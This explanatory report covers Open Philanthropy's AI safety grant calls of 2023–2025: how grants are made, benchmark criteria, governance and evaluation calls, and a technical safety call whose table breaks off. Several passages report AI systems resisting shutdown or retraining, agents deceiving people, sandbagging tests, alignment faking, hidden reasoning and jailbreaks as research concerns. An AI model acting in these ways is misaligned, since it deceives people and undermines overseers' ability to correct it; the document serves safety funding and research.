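# Open Philanthropy's open calls for AI safety proposals and the growth of its AI spending, 2023 to 2025

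## The funder, its money and how its grants are made

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, looks for good uses of charitable money and recommends grants for its donors to fund. Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. One cause they support is artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which covers research on making AI systems behave as intended and work on the laws, company rules and international agreements that steer AI development.

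Between November 2023 and February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened five public calls for AI safety proposals. In an open call, a funder states what it wants to pay for, and anyone eligible may apply. Over the same years, the amount it set aside for AI safety rose steeply. Whether the two are connected depends on whose money it is, who decides on a grant, and when a dollar counts as spent.

### Whose money it is

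The organisation began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some of them to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) but stayed close to Tuna and Moskovitz. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that for most of its history it was mainly "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

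Other donors arrived late and supplied about 15% of the funds that the organisation raised or directed in 2024, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* by its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025). That was over $100 million, and by November the 2025 figure was already more than double that, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Little of this money seems to have gone to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. Good Ventures therefore probably provided most of the AI safety money from 2023 to 2025.

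Some of the money came from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance told applicants that their funding might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such opportunities. Berger notes that the public grants database generally leaves out grants funded by other donors, so a count based on it could miss proposals that those philanthropists funded through the call.

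Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI since 2015. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divide that work into finding out what AI systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and building up the field's people and institutions.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 but kept its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures. Outsiders had come to treat it and Good Ventures as the same thing, and it wanted to be seen as an adviser to many donors, which it was becoming. The main change was that its internal programs became funds that any large donor can join. Each fund now keeps its own list of grants, replacing a single central database. The short pages explaining most individual grants cover only 2012 to mid-2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. All five calls opened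 under the old name, and only the governance call was still open when the name changed.

### An ordinary grant

A computer scientist at an American university who has an idea for testing AI systems can come to the funder's attention without applying. Usually, someone at the funder finds her or a colleague in the field mentions her. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes what happens next.

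A staff member, called the grant investigator, first talks with the applicant and writes a short note for a senior colleague. If the colleague agrees the idea is worth pursuing, the funder declares "strong interest". This early check is largely for the applicant's benefit. Toner, who managed the process at the time, explains in an early account, *Our Grantmaking So Far*, that the funder did not want people to spend long hours arguing for grants it was never going to make.

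The investigation itself takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the scientist's time, though complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. She explains what she wants to do, what could go wrong and what she would do with a larger or smaller grant. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to a manager and the senior leadership, who decide within a week or two, typically without asking the scientist for anything more. Approval at this stage is conditional, but in practice it is the decision to make the grant.

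The company that employs most of Open Philanthropy's staff generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to an affiliated grantmaking entity or to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. The last two hold the money in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity that makes grants the donor proposes. The organization that pays does its own legal checks and may refuse a grant, but over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been funded. In most of the exceptions, the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

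In 2024 the median wait for payment was 50 days for American universities, 22 for other American nonprofits and for individuals, 40 for nonprofits abroad and 76 for universities abroad. The page is inconsistent about whether the wait is counted from conditional or formal approval. For the computer scientist, that makes roughly three to five months from the start of the investigation to payment. Afterwards the investigator may check in about every six months, and a renewal requires a new investigation.

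The investigator has a lot of influence over which grants are made. Toner's account describes a rule, as of March 2017, that senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of what a program officer granted. For up to another 40%, they needed only to find it easy to imagine supporting the case if they knew more. The last 10% needed only basic checks. The rule was meant to let someone who knows a field well act on that knowledge, even without evidence that would persuade a committee. The obvious drawback is that the grants depend on whom that person happens to know.

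### The same grant through an open call

For years Open Philanthropy deliberately did not ask for applications. Toner reasoned that applicants waste time tailoring documents to each funder, so the funder should do the writing. Unsolicited proposals rarely succeeded. This is consistent with the success rate of about 1–2% given by Granted AI, a second-hand source that lists grants and reposts the funder's application page.

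An open call changes the start of the grant process. In the governance call, applicants first filled in an expression of interest, a short form that the funder suggested should take no more than an hour. The funder aimed to answer within three weeks. Successful applicants then typically received a longer form, which was expected to take two to six hours, and were due to hear within another three weeks whether a grant investigation would follow. The usual process applies from there, except that a proposal from an open application may skip the strong-interest stage. In its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, Coefficient Giving promised a quicker process, with a 300-word expression of interest, an answer within two weeks, and a funding decision roughly two months after the full proposal.

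Open Philanthropy began taking applications on 10 November 2023 for benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that test what an AI system can do (Cotra 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). One resulting grant went to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark, led by Graham Neubig, on the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*, which copies the funder's entry, lists the grant as $547,452, awarded in March 2024. The award therefore came less than five months after the call opened, about as long as an ordinary grant might take. Outsiders can attribute the grant to the call only because the entry mentions that the money came via a request for proposals.

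In its governance call, the funder advised people it had already supported to contact their grant investigator directly. Renewals and expansions could easily bypass the form, so money that came through it is more likely than the funder's AI grants in general to have gone to newcomers.

### Why open a call, and what it costs

The most natural reason for an open call is to reach more people. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict of interest policy that its grant investigators often have close ties to other funders and grantees in their field. Investigators find good projects through these ties, but they also miss people whom nobody in their circle has met. In its technical safety call, the funder specifically invited researchers who had "barely thought about" the topics.

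Open Philanthropy described the same call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for AI safety funding. An open call can reveal demand that a funder misses when it finds its own grantees. But Open Philanthropy also urged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they would accept a grant. That increases the number of applications and makes it harder to interpret, since some of them reflect how easy it was to write 300 words rather than demand for money.

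A call also lets a funder ask every applicant the same questions and compare their plans side by side, though it is doubtful how much this mattered here. Open Philanthropy assessed applications as they came in. For the governance call, it set no number of grants in advance and would fund any proposal that met its general standard, so early applicants did not have to compete with later ones.

Staff time was a constraint on this grantmaking. Open Philanthropy had nearly 150 staff across all its causes at the end of 2024, including people who never handle grants. From the start, it warned governance applicants that it might have to pause the call for lack of capacity, and that most of them would get no feedback on their first form. When Coefficient Giving closed the call in January 2026, it said it wanted staff to spend more time actively looking for gaps in the field and less on this call.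 It expected a call on a related subject, AI tools for better reasoning and decisions, to take up most of its Forecasting team's grantmaking time for as long as that call was guaranteed to stay open.

Staff can't look for grantees while they are reading applications. Some of the money granted through a call may therefore replace money that the same staff would have granted by the ordinary route, and some successful applicants might have found funding without the call. The total of a call's grants is better read as an upper limit on what the call added.

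### The call of 2021

Open Philanthropy published an earlier request for proposals on 28 October 2021. It covered AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems more capable than their designers to try to do what those designers intended. Open Philanthropy had first posted an unfinished draft on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, and asked for comments. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, by abergal (2021), the forum name of Asya Bergal, who helped write the request, collects the final text. It covered four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and truthful AI. Open Philanthropy wrote that anyone could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years.

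The grants appear as a single entry dated April 2022, with recipients at a number of universities, but the total differs between copies of the entry. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives $14,459,002, another Open Philanthropy copy gives $15,700,072, and Good Ventures' copy of the same title gives $16,604,737. The funder most likely added grants without changing the entry's date, since the Good Ventures copy lists Yonatan Belinkov, an interpretability researcher at the Technion in Israel, who is missing from the same part of the $15.7 million copy. The highest total is about 15% above the lowest, and sums of call money taken from the database are likely to have errors of about this size. A single line in the database may also cover a dozen or more separate projects.

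### When a grant counts as spent

"Spending" here can mean commitments, the money a funder has decided to grant, or disbursements, the money it has paid out. If Open Philanthropy approved a three-year grant of $3 million in December 2024, the whole $3 million would count as a 2024 commitment, but the disbursements would be about $1 million in each of the next three years. If it approved the grant in January 2025 instead, the commitment would count toward 2025, while the payments would hardly change.

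The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the funder approves nothing else in 2025, its commitments fall from $3 million to zero in the same year that the grantee receives its first million and starts hiring.

A third quantity is the grantee's own spending. A university that gets all its grant money at once may take years to use it. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* uses the potentially misleading term "formally committed" for money that the grantee has spent or has signed a contract to spend.

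Commitments are the better measure of what the calls did because they are recorded when the funder decides to make a grant. When Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected to "spend" the money for its technical safety call within five months, it must have meant commitments, since a typical project would run for six months to two years. The measure's weakness is that a few large multi-year grants, approved just before or just after New Year, can make a year look much better or worse than it was.

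### The dates of the five calls

Two of the calls concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The closing dates for these two calls come from notices in two Coefficient Giving sources, one of which is its *Request for Proposals* on real-world impacts. Berger gives only the year the governance call opened. The deadlines of the two calls from early 2025 come from an Open Philanthropy newsletter. The technical safety form stayed open until 15 July for applicants whom the funder had asked for revisions and for a few late applicants. Open Philanthropy had other open applications in these years too, including a 2024 call for building the field's capacity to deal with risks from advanced AI.

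| Call | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for LLM agents | 10 November 2023 | 26 July 2024 |
| Real-world impacts of LLM systems | 10 November 2023 | 3 May 2024 |
| AI governance | 2024 | 25 January 2026 |
| Improving capability evaluations | Early February 2025 | 1 April 2025 |
| Technical AI safety research | February 2025 | 15 April 2025 |

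## What the 2023 and 2024 calls offered

The two calls of November 2023 grew out of a disagreement among AI experts. Some expected agents built on large language models to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought the models would change a few sectors modestly and then run into fundamental limits. Cotra, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for research on AI risks, offered to fund people who could produce better evidence on the question. In its 2024 governance call, Open Philanthropy treated the risks as serious enough to prepare for and offered to fund that work.

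### Why the existing tests could not settle it

Open Philanthropy argued that hardly any of the many benchmarks available in 2023 were relevant to the disagreement. Most, such as the exam-style test MMLU, checked whether a chatbot answered self-contained questions correctly. A system can do that well and still be unable to complete a piece of work from start to finish. A few benchmarks put agents into video games or text adventures, where it is unclear what a score means for the real world. Most of the other agent benchmarks set realistic but small tasks on the web.

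*WebArena* (2023) tests agents on such errands. Its websites are modeled on popular kinds of real ones but cut off from the live internet, so that different agents face the same conditions. In one task, the agent has to find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan a route between them on a map and write the route into a file in a software repository. Its creators thought this took sophisticated, long-term planning. Open Philanthropy answered that even if an agent did all such tasks perfectly, we still would not know how close it was to doing a professional's job.

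The best evidence for this complaint is in a footnote to the call. In late 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought forecasters and subject experts together to debate the risk of catastrophes. The most worried third gave a median estimate of 7.5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected about the same scores by 2030 on two standard benchmarks, roughly 87% on a set of mathematics problems and 89% on MMLU, so AI reaching those scores could not show either group to be wrong.

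A follow-up project did find a question about testing on which the camps disagreed. The question was whether, by 2030, evaluators would conclude that AI systems could work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. The worried group gave this a median probability of 28.3%, and the skeptics gave it 1%. The skeptics' forecasts also implied that they would become more worried if evaluators reached that conclusion. Open Philanthropy called this evidence preliminary, but it fits well with the case for harder and more realistic tests.

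Open Philanthropy hoped that high scores on such tests would worry the skeptics and low scores would reassure the worried, but reassurance is harder to get. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four simple agents on 12 tasks that involved acquiring resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to new challenges. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that further training of existing models might already produce much more competent agents. A low score is therefore mostly evidence about the agents tested, and does little to settle the experts' disagreement, which was about future agents.

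### The three properties of a good benchmark

To be eligible, a project had to produce both a set of tasks in which an agent pursues an objective by acting on an outside environment and the results of at least one agent on those tasks. The environment could include people. One example task was to prepare a good dinner for four, one of them vegetarian, within a budget and two hours. The agent would have to order the ingredients online, hire a cook and tell the cook what to do.

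Among eligible projects, Open Philanthropy preferred those with three properties, which it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

*Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, means how closely a measurement reflects the thing it is meant to measure. A survey of life satisfaction, for example, will be off if some unhappy people say they are satisfied because it sounds better. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure how much LLM agents would soon affect the real world. Reorganizing the code of a large program is a good task by this standard, since software engineers do it for a living. Winning at chess is a poor one, because a skeptic and an enthusiast would draw quite different conclusions from the same result. The call allowed games, but anyone proposing one had to argue that it was a valid measure despite being artificial.

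Tasks are *consequential* if an agent that could do them would have a massive effect on the economy or pose massive risks. Only the hardest tasks in a benchmark had to meet this standard. The call's most ambitious example, suggested by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, was telling an AI system to make a million dollars. Finding the café nearest to a university library, a task in *WebArena*, clearly does not meet the standard.

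A task can be valid without being consequential, as the example of WebShop, a simulated online shop, shows. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for Open Philanthropy's webinar for applicants, uses WebShop to illustrate construct validity because it tests whether skill in the simulation carries over to real online shops. The call itself lists WebShop among the benchmarks whose tasks are too limited.

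In practice, the threshold was much lower than a million dollars. The hardest tasks should take a typical human expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession at least a few hours. Hours are easier to estimate than consequences but are only a rough guide to them, since plenty of work takes hours and has little consequence. Open Philanthropy also reserved the right to fund benchmarks below the threshold if it received too few good proposals above it.

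On a *continuous scale*, scores rise gradually as agents improve, which gives people some warning. If a benchmark recorded only whether an agent made the million dollars, an agent that made $900,000 would get the same zero as one that made nothing, and the first sign of progress would be complete success. A better task is to improve the performance of a small machine-learning model, because there is often no obvious limit to how much a more competent agent could improve it.

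A coarse scale can hide much of what an agent achieved. Kinniment and colleagues graded each attempt as complete, partially complete or incomplete, though an agent might take hundreds of actions on a hard task. In one attempt, an agent built on GPT-4 had to trick a volunteer with a fake message. It researched the person and wrote a reasonable email, but then made an unconvincing web page. Open Philanthropy suggested finer measures, such as asking experts to rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent got, or counting how often a person had to help. It said it did not know how to guarantee a smooth scale. Scores on several benchmarks had recently risen from below 10% to above 50% in a short time.

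The webinar slides give examples of a suitable range of difficulty. A hacking benchmark could start with well-known attacks on databases and end with the discovery of new security flaws. A mathematics benchmark could run from existing competition-style problems to results good enough to publish in a journal.

To get these properties, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up a lot of what benchmark designers normally want. A task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars to run. People could use their judgment to grade the results, and the same agent could do well on one run and badly on the next. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough, compared with the 812 in WebArena.

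The call did not resolve one difficulty with scoring. If a benchmark has ten tasks and scores each as pass or fail, one more success raises the total by ten percentage points, which is hardly continuous. Partial credit helps, but it requires more human judgment, and a skeptic who doesn't like the score can always question the graders. This undermines the purpose of the exercise, which was to produce results that people who already disagree would accept.

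### What the benchmark call left out, and its terms

The call funded work to measure what AI agents could do rather than make them safer. Open Philanthropy excluded tests of agents' values, ethics or fairness, and tests of whether they refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to know how competent agents are when they don't refuse. It also excluded projects to build better agents or to apply language models to good causes, such as tools for doctors or translation into less common languages. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that measuring capabilities might also speed up their development, but judged that the benefits were greater.

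Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, for teams of one to ten people. The money could cover salaries, contractors, office space and the considerable cost of running models. Academics, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies could all apply. A company could get only a restricted grant, which it had to spend on the agreed project. Such grants are legally and logistically harder to make, and Open Philanthropy warned that they might take longer.

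Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set out further terms while the call was open. Universities could take no more than 10% for overhead, such as buildings and administration. Anthropic had agreed to give grantees free access to its latest publicly released model. OpenAI would consider looser usage limits or special forms of access, but grantees still had to budget for what they used. This help was optional, though it came from companies whose products the benchmarks would test.

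In April 2024, Open Philanthropy replaced the original application form with an expression of interest of at most 300 words, then clarified that tests of refusals or values were ineligible. The clarification suggests that a fair number of applicants had misunderstood what the call was for.

The call also pointed applicants to tasks and software from METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, is married to Cotra and co-wrote Kinniment and colleagues' study. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in a footnote and added that Christiano no longer worked for either organization. People close to the funder had helped produce the example it used to define a hard enough task, though this does not discredit the criteria.

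### Everything else

The companion call, which the webinar slides introduce as "Everything else", was for studies of questions such as how many people use language models at work and whether the models help them. Benchmarks don't measure this because they test an agent working by itself.

Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems* lists eight kinds of project. The first is randomized productivity trials, in which researchers give a random group of workers access to an AI tool and compare them with the rest. In a GitHub study, programmers with its Copilot assistant took about one hour to write a small web server, compared with about two hours for those without it. In a Harvard Business School study, consultants with access to GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than a control group, but did some tasks worse. Such trials can detect large effects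 from a tool that can't do the whole job alone, and can also show that a model with impressive scores makes some people's work worse.

Four of the other suggestions were ways of finding out what was already happening:

- **Polls.** Open Philanthropy had seen only informal surveys of who uses language models and for what, and wanted some with proper random sampling.
- **Interviews.** Researchers could talk to people who build agents into products, invest in them or use them in a business.
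- **Case studies.** A project might collect thousands of accounts of people trying to use the models in their jobs, for example from Reddit. Open Philanthropy accepted that these would not be a representative sample.
- **Key numbers.** These included the revenue of AI products, the construction of data centers and real interest rates, which might reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy.

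Open Philanthropy also suggested games in which members of the public guess what a model can do and then check, a frequently updated overview of all the evidence, and expert forecasts from surveys or forecasting tournaments. It was especially interested in conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a certain kind of economic disruption if agents reached a given score on a given benchmark. These forecasts would connect the two calls, because a benchmark score means little to a policymaker until somebody says what is likely to follow from it. Experts who commit to an answer beforehand also can't easily reinterpret the score afterwards.

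The impacts call was much looser than the benchmark call. It had no equivalent of the three Cs and no list of required outputs, and it explicitly presented its list of projects as examples. Those examples make the reason fairly clear, since a randomized trial and an online guessing game have no common standard of quality. Open Philanthropy expected the proposals to vary more in how far they served its priorities. It warned that it was more likely to reject them and might take longer over those it funded, and it asked people whose idea would fit the benchmark call to apply there.

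### The governance call

Experts still disagreed about the risks of AI when Open Philanthropy issued its 2024 call. Open Philanthropy wrote that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years, because people misuse them or lose control of them. It invited proposals in six subject areas but did not sort many of its example projects by subject, so some of the pairings in this table are a matter of judgment.

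| Subject area | What the work is about | A project that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Technical tools and answers that make governance more workable | Security standards to stop the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Policy development | Government policies in enough detail to debate and carry out | A different way to implement a policy that someone has already proposed |
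| Frontier company policy | Practices that leading AI companies could adopt, or that governments could require of them | A protocol for reporting incidents |
| International AI governance | Cooperation between the most important states | A historical study of how countries managed an earlier dangerous technology |
| Law | Legal frameworks, including liability and antitrust | An analysis of who should pay when an advanced AI system causes harm |
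| Strategic analysis and threat modeling | How advanced AI might arrive and what could go wrong | A study of how the computing power used to train AI has grown |

Open Philanthropy said it would consider exceptional proposals outside these areas if they could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It excluded governance work that was unlikely to be highly relevant to those risks. Its standard was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes civilization at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A study of whether hiring software treats applicants fairly would presumably fail this test, however good it was. Open Philanthropy also turned away proposals better suited to another of its AI calls, and individuals seeking money for graduate study or a career change, for whom it had a separate program.

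Applicants could propose four types of work. *Research projects* included policy reports and legal analysis as well as academic papers. *Training or mentorship programs* included fellowships, courses and workshops, either for people entering the field or for officials who needed to understand it. *General support* is money that an organization can spend as it sees fit. Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for this, looking for organizations with a proven record and plans that closely resembled their past successes. *Other projects* included conferences, rewards for finding security flaws and a database of AI incidents. Open Philanthropy generally did not welcome proposals for new organizations with several broad aims, although a focused project could sometimes justify founding one.

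The funder named six criteria:

- **Theory of change:** is there a plausible account of how the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe?
- **Track record:** has the applicant managed similar work before, or shown promise of being able to?
- **Strategic judgment:** does the applicant reason openly and decide well under uncertainty?
- **Project risks:** does the applicant know which things are most likely to go wrong, as opposed to listing everything that might?
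- **Cost-effectiveness:** is the budget reasonable, counting the time the project takes from other people?
- **Scale:** is the grant a suitable size for a first one?

The expression of interest took an hour to complete and dealt mainly with the applicant's theory of change, track record and judgment. Applicants therefore had to look credible on this form before anyone examined their budget.

The call was open to anyone in any country, but for research, Open Philanthropy preferred a leader with a record of high-quality work and a project based at, or closely tied to, an established institution such as a think tank or academic lab. It made exceptions for unusually promising and well-defined projects, especially ones with experienced advisors. It also told applicants that familiarity with its general outlook on AI would probably help them, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree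 with its staff. The call seems best suited to people who were experienced in their own field but new to Open Philanthropy, such as an established legal scholar who had never written about AI catastrophes.

A first grant under the governance call would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years, or $200,000 to $4 million in all, with no fixed maximum. These terms appear both in the version that Open Philanthropy had online in 2025 and in the one that Coefficient Giving left up after closing the call in January 2026. The benchmark call's range of $300,000 to $3 million was for the whole grant, not for each year, so the governance call allowed somewhat larger first grants than a quick comparison suggests. Open Philanthropy preferred that other funders pay for projects under $200,000 a year, but people whom those funders had turned down could still apply.

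In a footnote, Open Philanthropy qualified its offer to share strong applications with more than 20 other philanthropists. Each gave far less to the field than Open Philanthropy did and was typically interested in only a narrow part of what it recommended, and as a group they did not act on most of its recommendations. Still, Open Philanthropy estimated that they would probably give more than $50 million to this kind of work in 2024, and told applicants that letting it share their proposals would substantially improve their chances. It also warned that it would be unable to fund some proposals it liked.

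On 16 October 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it had received more applications than its staff could handle. It kept the call open but raised its standard for inviting applicants to the next stage, and said it would now reject some proposals that it would earlier have advanced. The published criteria stayed much the same, though the closed version of the call adds a statement that the funder is nonpartisan and welcomes proposals from across the political spectrum.

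The call documents are good evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted and whom it was prepared to consider, but much weaker evidence of what it went on to do, partly because it left itself so much room to make exceptions. For example, the Carnegie Mellon benchmark appears to be just what the call asked for, and its grant is within the expected range, but only Open Philanthropy's published grant record shows that the money came through the call. Nor can we tell from the call's criteria whether most of the money went to universities or to companies and independent researchers, who were equally eligible.

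## What the two calls of February 2025 offered

In early February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened two more calls, one for better tests of what AI systems can do and one for research on making the systems behave as intended. It had excluded the second subject from its 2023 benchmark call.

### Promises that depend on a test

By 2025, many proposals for governing AI depended on capability evaluations. A prominent one is the *if-then commitment*, in which a developer promises to take a certain precaution if its systems have a certain ability. For example, a company might promise that if one of its models can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, it will stop training more powerful models until it has better security. People who expect such a model next year and people who doubt it will ever exist can both accept this promise, because the company has little to do until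 a model passes the test. Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

People can agree on such a promise without agreeing about the future, which helps because experts' forecasts are far apart. On its page for the call, Coefficient Giving cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning experts. Their median estimates gave AI an even chance of automating all tasks by 2048 and all occupations by 2120. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 72-year gap suggests that many experts' answers depend on the question's wording.

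An if-then commitment fails if the company's test doesn't detect a dangerous ability, such as breaking into networks, because nobody then stops training. Open Philanthropy argued that evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play" because existing tests of dangerous abilities were too easy, researchers could not predict from today's results what a model would do after further improvements, and outside testers had too little access to the models. It invited proposals on all three problems. Its forum announcement, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and set a deadline of 1 April. Academics, nonprofits, companies and independent researchers could apply.

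One reader of the announcement doubted that better tests would help. He called the AI companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and thought that nobody could base a decision on the results of tests like Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The staff member who had posted the announcement answered that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks should not settle such decisions in the long term. The staff member considered Cybench a useful if imperfect indication of hacking ability, but said tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. This is a fair answer, but if the results are mainly for governments, better tests will matter only where a government is willing to act on them.

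### Tests that could prove a danger

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. An easy test can rule out a danger if a model fails it, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous. For example, a model that can't exploit a textbook security flaw presumably can't shut down a power grid either, but plenty of harmless software can exploit such flaws.

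Open Philanthropy's earlier grants had not achieved this, and it was now asking for harder benchmarks than it had fifteen months before. Grants from the 2023 call had paid for Cybench and for LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, and government institutes had already used both to test new models before release. But one of those models, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had reached human level or better in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench did not directly test whether a model could discover the kind of unknown security flaw that only elite hackers find.

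Scores on other tests were rising quickly too. The leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, when it came out. By the time of the call, OpenAI was reporting 25% for its o3 model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score had risen from 56% to 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for human experts. Open Philanthropy cautioned that OpenAI had run the FrontierMath test itself, had access to the problems, and let o3 use much more computing power than earlier models had used.

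The new call therefore set a much higher standard of difficulty. In 2023, the hardest tasks in a benchmark had to take a typical expert a few hours. Now they should challenge world-class experts and probably take them days. The tasks also had to measure abilities that could lead to a global catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy named four that particularly interested it:

- doing AI research, which could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to adapt, and which might give early warning of similar skill in biology or weapons development
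- adapting quickly to unfamiliar situations in which others are trying to win
- undermining human oversight, for example through persuasion
- carrying out a cyberattack from beginning to end

Applicants could propose a test of some other ability if they could show how a catastrophe would depend on it.

Construct validity, the match between a test and what it is supposed to measure, was still required. Gradual scoring, one of the "three Cs" in 2023, was now only a bonus. A likely reason is that the benchmarks were now meant to support if-then commitments, which need a line that people agree a model has or has not crossed. A smooth scale is more useful for tracking progress and getting some warning. Proposals also had to follow good scientific practice, which included keeping some tasks private so that a model could not do well just because it had seen the answers in training.

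### Predicting results and letting outsiders in

Open Philanthropy wanted research that could predict how much better tools or further training would improve a model's test results, and determine when a model needs retesting. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability in March might pass it in June, after someone gives it better tools or trains it a little further on similar tasks. A rule that only requires testing new models would miss this change, because the developer has not released a new one. Open Philanthropy cited a study in which additional training had raised GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points, while improvements to the agent software around it had made no statistically significant difference.

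Open Philanthropy grouped this research under the science of evaluations and listed many open questions, including whether a cheap test could predict the result of an expensive one, whether a developer could secretly train a model to do badly on a particular test, and how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. For this research, Open Philanthropy did not insist on studying catastrophic abilities, provided that the lessons would apply to them.

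The access problem is a conflict between outside testing and security. A company that tests its own model has a reason to play down the risks, so outsiders should check. But letting outsiders examine a valuable model gives thieves another way to steal it, and as security gets tighter, outside testers are likely to get less access. One response is to work out the minimum access a tester needs for each kind of conclusion. A more ambitious one is *verifiable auditing*, in which a company would prove a claim about its model, or prove that it had run an outsider's test properly, without handing over the model. Open Philanthropy conceded that doing this with the most advanced models would take significant breakthroughs.

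A week before the deadline, an Open Philanthropy staff member published *Evals projects I’d like to see, and a call to apply*, a personal view of what was still missing. The staff member wrote that many strong proposals for benchmarks had come in, but that there were still plenty of easy opportunities in access for outside testers and the science of evaluations, and was most excited about access. One suggestion was to compare how tests by companies, governments and trusted third parties might each fail.

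The imbalance is not very surprising. Academics know how to build and publish benchmarks, and the 2023 call had already paid some of them to do so. A project on access might need a cryptographer, a lawyer and some cooperation from an AI company. A funder can ask for such projects in an open call, but it still needs people who are able to propose them.

One reader also worried that measuring how much a model gains from better tools and further training would teach people how to make models more powerful, and suggested studying an old model instead. The author liked that idea but thought work on the newest models would give a better sense of their limits. If necessary, researchers could keep their methods private.

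### Two scenarios for the technical call

On 6 February, Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro announced the call for technical AI safety research on the forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on it over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Coefficient Giving still has the full call online, including the two scenarios that guided the choice of topics.

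In the first scenario, AI agents learn to do most of what office workers do within a few years, and people give them influence in companies, governments or armies. Some of these agents then turn out to be *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals nobody gave them. Open Philanthropy described its reasons for expecting this as "plausible (but not conclusive)". Existing systems sometimes acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained, and developers had not managed to build models that reliably kept to their rules. Open Philanthropy thought researchers could prepare by looking for the worst behavior of current models and deliberately producing misalignment in the laboratory to learn how to recognize it.

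In the second scenario, AI systems become far more capable than people, partly because human-level systems speed up AI research. Many safety methods would stop working. For example, developers commonly train a model by having people rate its answers, which works only while the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Open Philanthropy was not confident that any existing method would keep working, and it wanted a theory that could predict how a system will act in untested situations.

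Such a theory could easily come too late, since fundamental research often takes decades to produce anything usable. In a footnote to *A Call for AI Safety Research*, an earlier copy of the same call, Open Philanthropy gave three ways the theory might still arrive in time: AI might progress slowly, society might decide to slow it down, or AI assistants might finish the research. The difficulty with the third is that it relies on AI systems for safety research before anyone has established that they are safe. Open Philanthropy answered that research done now could make those early assistants more reliable.

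### Twenty-one research areas

The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Open Philanthropy put a star next to the areas it was most eager to fund and a dagger next to those where it would set a high bar. It advised anyone choosing between topics to avoid those with daggers and preferably pick one with a star.

| Cluster | What the work is about | Some of the areas | Number of areas |
|---|---|---|---|
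| Adversarial machine learning | One team tries to make an AI system keep to its rules, and another looks for cases where it breaks them | Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's rules; hidden triggers for bad behavior; removing dangerous knowledge | 5 (4 starred) |
| Sophisticated misbehavior | Finding out when models might deceive the people who train and test them | Pretending to be well-behaved during training; hidden meanings in a model's written reasoning; tricking human raters | 5 (2 starred) |
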